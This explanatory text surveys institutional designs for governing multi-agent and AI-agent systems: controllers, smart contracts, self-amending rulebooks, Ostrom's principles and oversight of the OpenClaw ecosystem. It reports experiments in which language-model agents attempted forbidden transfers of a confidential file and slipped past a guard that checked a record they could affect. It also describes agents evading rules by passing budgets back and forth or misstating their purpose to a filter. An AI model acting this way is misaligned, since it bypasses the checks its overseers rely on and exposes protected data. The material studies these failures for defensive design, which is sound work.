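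In one example, clients could overload a shared database. Each query uses one unit of budget, a regulator issues the budgets, and clients may pass units to one another. If client A sends 30 units to client B, A's controller deducts 30 before forwarding the message and B's controller adds 30 when it arrives, so no component needs a record of every client's balance. Each controller attaches a hash, a short fingerprint of its law, to its messages, and the receiving controller rejects any message whose hash does not match that of its own law.

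The organ norm suits this design because the requesting hospital's controller monitors every incoming offer and outgoing confirmation, so it can block the hospital from accepting a worse match.

Rules that depend on what several agents do are harder to enforce locally. In an amended version of the database law, a client that makes no query for ten seconds loses its budget, which its controller returns to the regulator. Two clients can evade this rule by passing the budget back and forth. For example, A could receive 100 units at time 0, pass them to B at time 9 and get them back at time 18. Each transfer starts a new ten-second period, and when an old period ends, that client has nothing left to return. The pair can keep the budget indefinitely without making a query, even though both controllers apply the law correctly. The designer could fix this by keeping the original deadline when the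 budget is transferred.

The design still requires trust. Minsky and Ungureanu mainly address accidental violations, such as those caused by a bug. To guard against malicious agents, somebody must certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and the controllers must sign their messages. The design also relies on a component called the secretary, which keeps the law and admits members but takes no part in their later exchanges.

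### Smart contracts and facts from outside the ledger

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend together. Each computer runs the program on the same entries in the same order, so all of them reach the same result without relying on one operator. In the purchase, a smart contract could act as the escrow service and hold the payment until delivery. If a payment and a cancellation cross in transit, the ledger puts them in a single order, as the shared artifacts described earlier do.

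AI agents can already carry out blockchain transactions autonomously. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes an add-on that enables this for agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

A smart contract can check a payment made on its own ledger, but it cannot check whether a parcel has arrived. Somebody has to report the delivery, usually through a service called an oracle, and the contract will release the money even if the report is false. The contract's mistakes can be corrected only if somebody has the power to change it, and the parties then have to trust that person.

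Filters that do not use a blockchain also depend on outside facts. The system in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* notifies agents of new material in a shared knowledge base, subject to restrictions such as a ban on use for marketing. In a test with 50 simulated agents, it blocked all 78 notices that would have broken a restriction and delivered all 80 permitted ones. But the filter relies on each agent's own description of its purpose, so a marketing agent could receive restricted material by describing itself as scientific.

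### Which record the enforcer trusts

An enforcer can also go wrong by relying on the wrong internal record. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested this with language models that had to delegate work on a confidential file. Delegating to a specialist in the same organisation earned the agent 2 to 10 points, depending on the scenario. Delegating to an outside specialist earned it 10 points, or 9 if it obtained the approval required to send the file outside. In some scenarios, the agent could also make the transfer legitimate by using an authorised process to remove sensitive content.

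The main experiment compared six regimes, with 384 episodes under each. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. One type of guard checked the permission currently shown on the file, while the other checked the original restriction and any authorised changes to it.

| Regime | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
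| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard using the current permission | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard using the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 violations under the first guard came from a set of 96 episodes in which ordinary processing could change the permission shown on the file without lifting the original restriction. The guard worked as designed, but it relied on a record that the agent could affect. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, so the same weakness matters much more with some models than with others.

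The two regimes with no violations worked differently. Under the detailed written rule, the agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the second guard, there were 51 episodes in which an agent attempted one, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the agent still finished the task properly.

The detailed written rule worked here, unlike the ban in the Cournot experiment, perhaps because the agent lost only one point in ten by complying and the rule required it to ask for approval.

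The comparison does not show that written rules are better than guards, because agents given the detailed rule learned that ordinary processing leaves the restriction in place, while agents under the first guard learned only that it checked the current permission. The experiment also provides little evidence about interaction between agents, because only one agent made decisions and the task ended as soon as that agent delegated the work successfully. Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true violation rate could be close to 1 per cent.

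In a second experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each submitted one request, limited to 30 units. When agents pursuing their own payoff did not know the limit, none of the 256 requests from those that needed less than 30 was for exactly 30. When they knew it, 7 were. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. When agents were also told to request only what the task needed, the number fell to zero in both groups. Publishing a limit can therefore lead some agents to request the full amount even when they need less, though the effect was small.

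### Agents that vote on their own rules

A rule that worked at the start may become wasteful or unfair as conditions change. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a system in which agents can change the rules while it is running. At level 0, the agents share a resource such as a processor, and a chair decides who may use it next. At level 1 they vote on the rules of level 0, and at level 2 they vote on the rules of level 1.

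The designer decides which rules are open to change. In the example, level 0 has three such rules:

- The chair may choose the next user in one of four ways, such as first come, first served or at random.
- The same agent may receive the resource at most 3, 6 or 9 times in a row.
- The user may use the resource for anything, or only for the purpose it stated beforehand.

These options give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rulebooks. Artikis excludes three of them because they would prioritize agents with a certain stated purpose and then let those agents use the resource for something else.

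An agent can propose a rule change, but another agent must second it. If nobody objects, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise the agents debate it and then vote. Agents that have been sanctioned for breaking a rule lose their vote.

Artikis separates the power to propose a change from the permission to do so. A proposal is permitted only if the new rulebook is close enough to the current one and is expected either to perform adequately or to improve on it. To measure closeness, the designer assigns a number to each option and calculates the distance between rulebooks. This favours gradual change, but a majority can still adopt a forbidden proposal if the agent that made it had the power to.

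In one run, six agents share a processor on a first-come, first-served basis, and changing the level 0 rules requires a 75 per cent majority. Agents 3 and 5 are waiting behind others and would prefer a random choice.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | Agent 3 proposes a simple majority for level 1. Agent 1 objects and agent 5 seconds the proposal | The agents debate it and vote at level 2, where 75 per cent is required |
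| 28–31 | Five agents vote for the change and one against | It passes with 83 per cent |
| 35–39 | Agent 5 proposes choosing users at random. Agent 3 seconds the proposal and agent 2 objects | The proposal is valid but forbidden because of its poor expected performance, so agent 5 loses its vote |
| 51–54 | Three agents vote for the change and two against | It passes with 60 per cent |
| 58 | The chair gives the processor to agent 3 | Agent 3 has overtaken agents 1 and 2 |

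The second change would have failed under the original 75 per cent rule, even if agent 5 had kept its vote. Agent 2 helped to lower the threshold, then voted against the second change and lost its place in the queue. The institution followed its own procedures throughout but ended up with rules expected to perform worse than the old ones.

A designer could prevent this by removing the agents' power to propose rules with low expected performance, not just their permission to do so. The agents could not then adopt such a rule even in an emergency that the performance estimate did not account for.

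Rule changes also take time to spread in a decentralised system. Artikis describes work by Constantin Serban and Naftaly Minsky on changing the law in law-governed interaction. A new law reaches the controllers at different times, so for a while they apply different versions. Under the basic hash check, controllers with different versions would reject each other's messages until both had the update.

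### Ostrom's principles in a simulation

Elinor Ostrom found similar levels of rules in communities that manage shared resources such as water or forests. Operational rules determine who may take how much. Collective-choice rules determine how the community chooses the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who sets the collective-choice rules. The higher-level rules are harder to change, so people can rely on them when planning.

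Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* reports that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them. In laboratory experiments, people took too much from a shared resource when they were isolated and anonymous, but took less when they could talk to one another.

Ostrom identified eight principles behind communities that lasted. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote six of them as logical rules and tested them in a simulation. The six were clear boundaries, allocation rules suited to local conditions, participation in choosing those rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions and easy ways to resolve disputes.

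The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units. Each member asked for 50 units on average in nine steps out of ten, so together they requested about 4,500 units per step. The pool refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps, and the institution failed if the pool ran out or no members remained. Members could choose to serve requests in order, which suits times of plenty, or to ration. In some runs, half the members could take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation. Some runs also included 5 per cent of members making accidental errors. In every run, half the outsiders took resources illegally.

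The table gives the amount the agents used over a whole run, averaged over 100 trials. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002 thousand units.

| Members | Principles in force | Thousands of units used |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries and allocation rules | 780 |
| All comply | The same, with members voting on the allocation method | 1,993 |
| All comply | Voting and light monitoring | 1,829 |
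| All comply | Voting and frequent monitoring | 405 |
| Half overuse | Voting, no monitoring | 606 |
| Half overuse | Voting and light monitoring | 734 |
| Half overuse | Voting and frequent monitoring | 1,306 |
| Half overuse, with accidents | Voting, no monitoring | 765 |
| Half overuse, with accidents | Voting and monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | 1,000 |
| Half overuse, with accidents | The same, with graduated sanctions instead | 1,537 |
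| Half overuse, with accidents | The same, with appeals | 1,581 |

Monitoring helped only when enough members cheated to justify the resources it used. Each check used 50 units. Frequent monitoring checked a tenth of the members in each step, so with 100 members it used 500 units per step, a ninth of their normal demand. When everyone complied, frequent monitoring exhausted the pool before step 150 in every trial. When half the members took too much, every institution without monitoring failed before step 160, whereas 70 per cent of those with frequent monitoring survived.

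Graduated sanctions helped because some violations were accidents. Expelling members for a first offence removed far more than the 50 who were configured to take too much. Under graduated sanctions, offenders lost access for five steps, then ten, then fifteen before being expelled, and many changed their behaviour. Appeals kept even more members in the institution, but some deliberate offenders won their appeals, which caused a few institutions to fail early.

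Voting brought the largest improvement, but the comparison with an outside authority favored it. Members chose the allocation method at every step, while the authority used the same reasoning but chose only every 50 steps. An authority that chose at every step might have done just as well. Voting also used no resources, and the monitors never made a mistake.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an enduring institution. This is too strong, since three of the principles were enough when all members complied. Their results on monitoring support a more modest conclusion, that an institution has to adjust its rules to its members' behaviour. The simulated institution could not adjust its monitoring, because the researchers set in advance how often it monitored members.

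### When one rulebook must obey another

Members who can change their own rules may adopt one that breaks a higher rule, such as a national law. The dissertation *Governing Governance* gives a formal method for detecting this. In its model, lower institutions issue concrete rules, higher institutions place more abstract requirements on those rules, and counts-as rules connect the two levels. Its case study checks data-retention regulations against a European directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

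A marketplace could use the method as follows. Suppose it obliges sellers to keep every buyer's address for a year, while a higher law forbids marketplaces from requiring the storage of personal data without consent. If keeping an address counts as storing personal data, the marketplace's rule violates the law whenever it applies to a buyer who has not consented. The marketplace is at fault for imposing the duty, even if no seller has yet kept an address.

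When a program finds such a violation, it looks for the smallest set of changes to the counts-as rules that would restore compliance, in order to stay as close as possible to the designer's original intentions. A person still has to judge the result, because a small change to the text can have a large effect on buyers and sellers.

The dissertation also formalises how an institution may change its rules. For instance, a vote can count as enacting a change. It is difficult to determine whether a change is legal because the change may alter the conditions on which its legality depends. If a vote lowers the majority required for later votes, a program must keep track of which threshold applied to each vote. In the processor example, applying the new threshold to earlier votes could make proposals that had properly failed count as passed.

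### Who governs the institution

Sceptics may object that an institution only replaces the problem of controlling the agents with that of controlling whoever runs the institution. The operator of a proxy can favour its friends, and whoever writes a smart contract can write it in their own interest. In Pitt and colleagues' design, one agent, the head, counts the votes, imposes sanctions and decides appeals, so a member sanctioned unfairly would have to appeal to the agent that imposed the sanction.

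The move still makes the problem smaller, because a buyer that cannot inspect the programs of a thousand sellers can read one public rulebook and check one log of decisions against it. The institution can also divide the work, so that one agent imposes sanctions and another hears appeals. Ostrom's principle on monitoring requires that monitors use the resource or are accountable to those who do, and an institution that is an accountable agent can have duties towards its members. These measures reduce the trust required, but somebody must still decide whether the institution has fulfilled its duties.

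Giving members a vote answers the objection only in part. In Artikis's system, nobody can change the rules of the top level, so its designer keeps the final say over how members amend the rest. Adding another level would only make that new level the one nobody can change. Voting also depends on knowing who the members are. The change to random selection passed by three votes to two, so an owner able to register two more agents could have defeated it. An open marketplace would have to give votes to principals instead of agents, and somebody would have to verify who those principals are.

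In practice, the chain of oversight can end with people and courts outside the software. If an organ-allocation program handles a hospital's complaint unfairly, the hospital could take it to the public authority responsible for the program. Such appeals are harder when agents from many countries interact on a network that no authority runs. Ruan examined such a case, the ecosystem around OpenClaw, whose users independently deploy AI agents across the Internet. Any community member could publish add-ons in its registry, which offered more than 10,700, and one attack involved 1,184 malicious add-ons.

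Ruan assessed the ecosystem using the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that a society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divided these functions into 64 yes-or-no checks, and the ecosystem passed at most 19 per cent of them. It had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The score depends on Parsons's categories and on public documents, and does not show that filling the gaps would make the agents safer. Ruan also concedes that the theory assumes societies tend towards integration, whereas hostile agents may treat institutions as obstacles to bypass.

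Ruan wants human values to constrain the rules, and the rules to constrain what agents may do. This gives people the final say, but leaves open which people would have it on a network that crosses jurisdictions. Ruan also argues that institutions are easier to introduce before habits are established.
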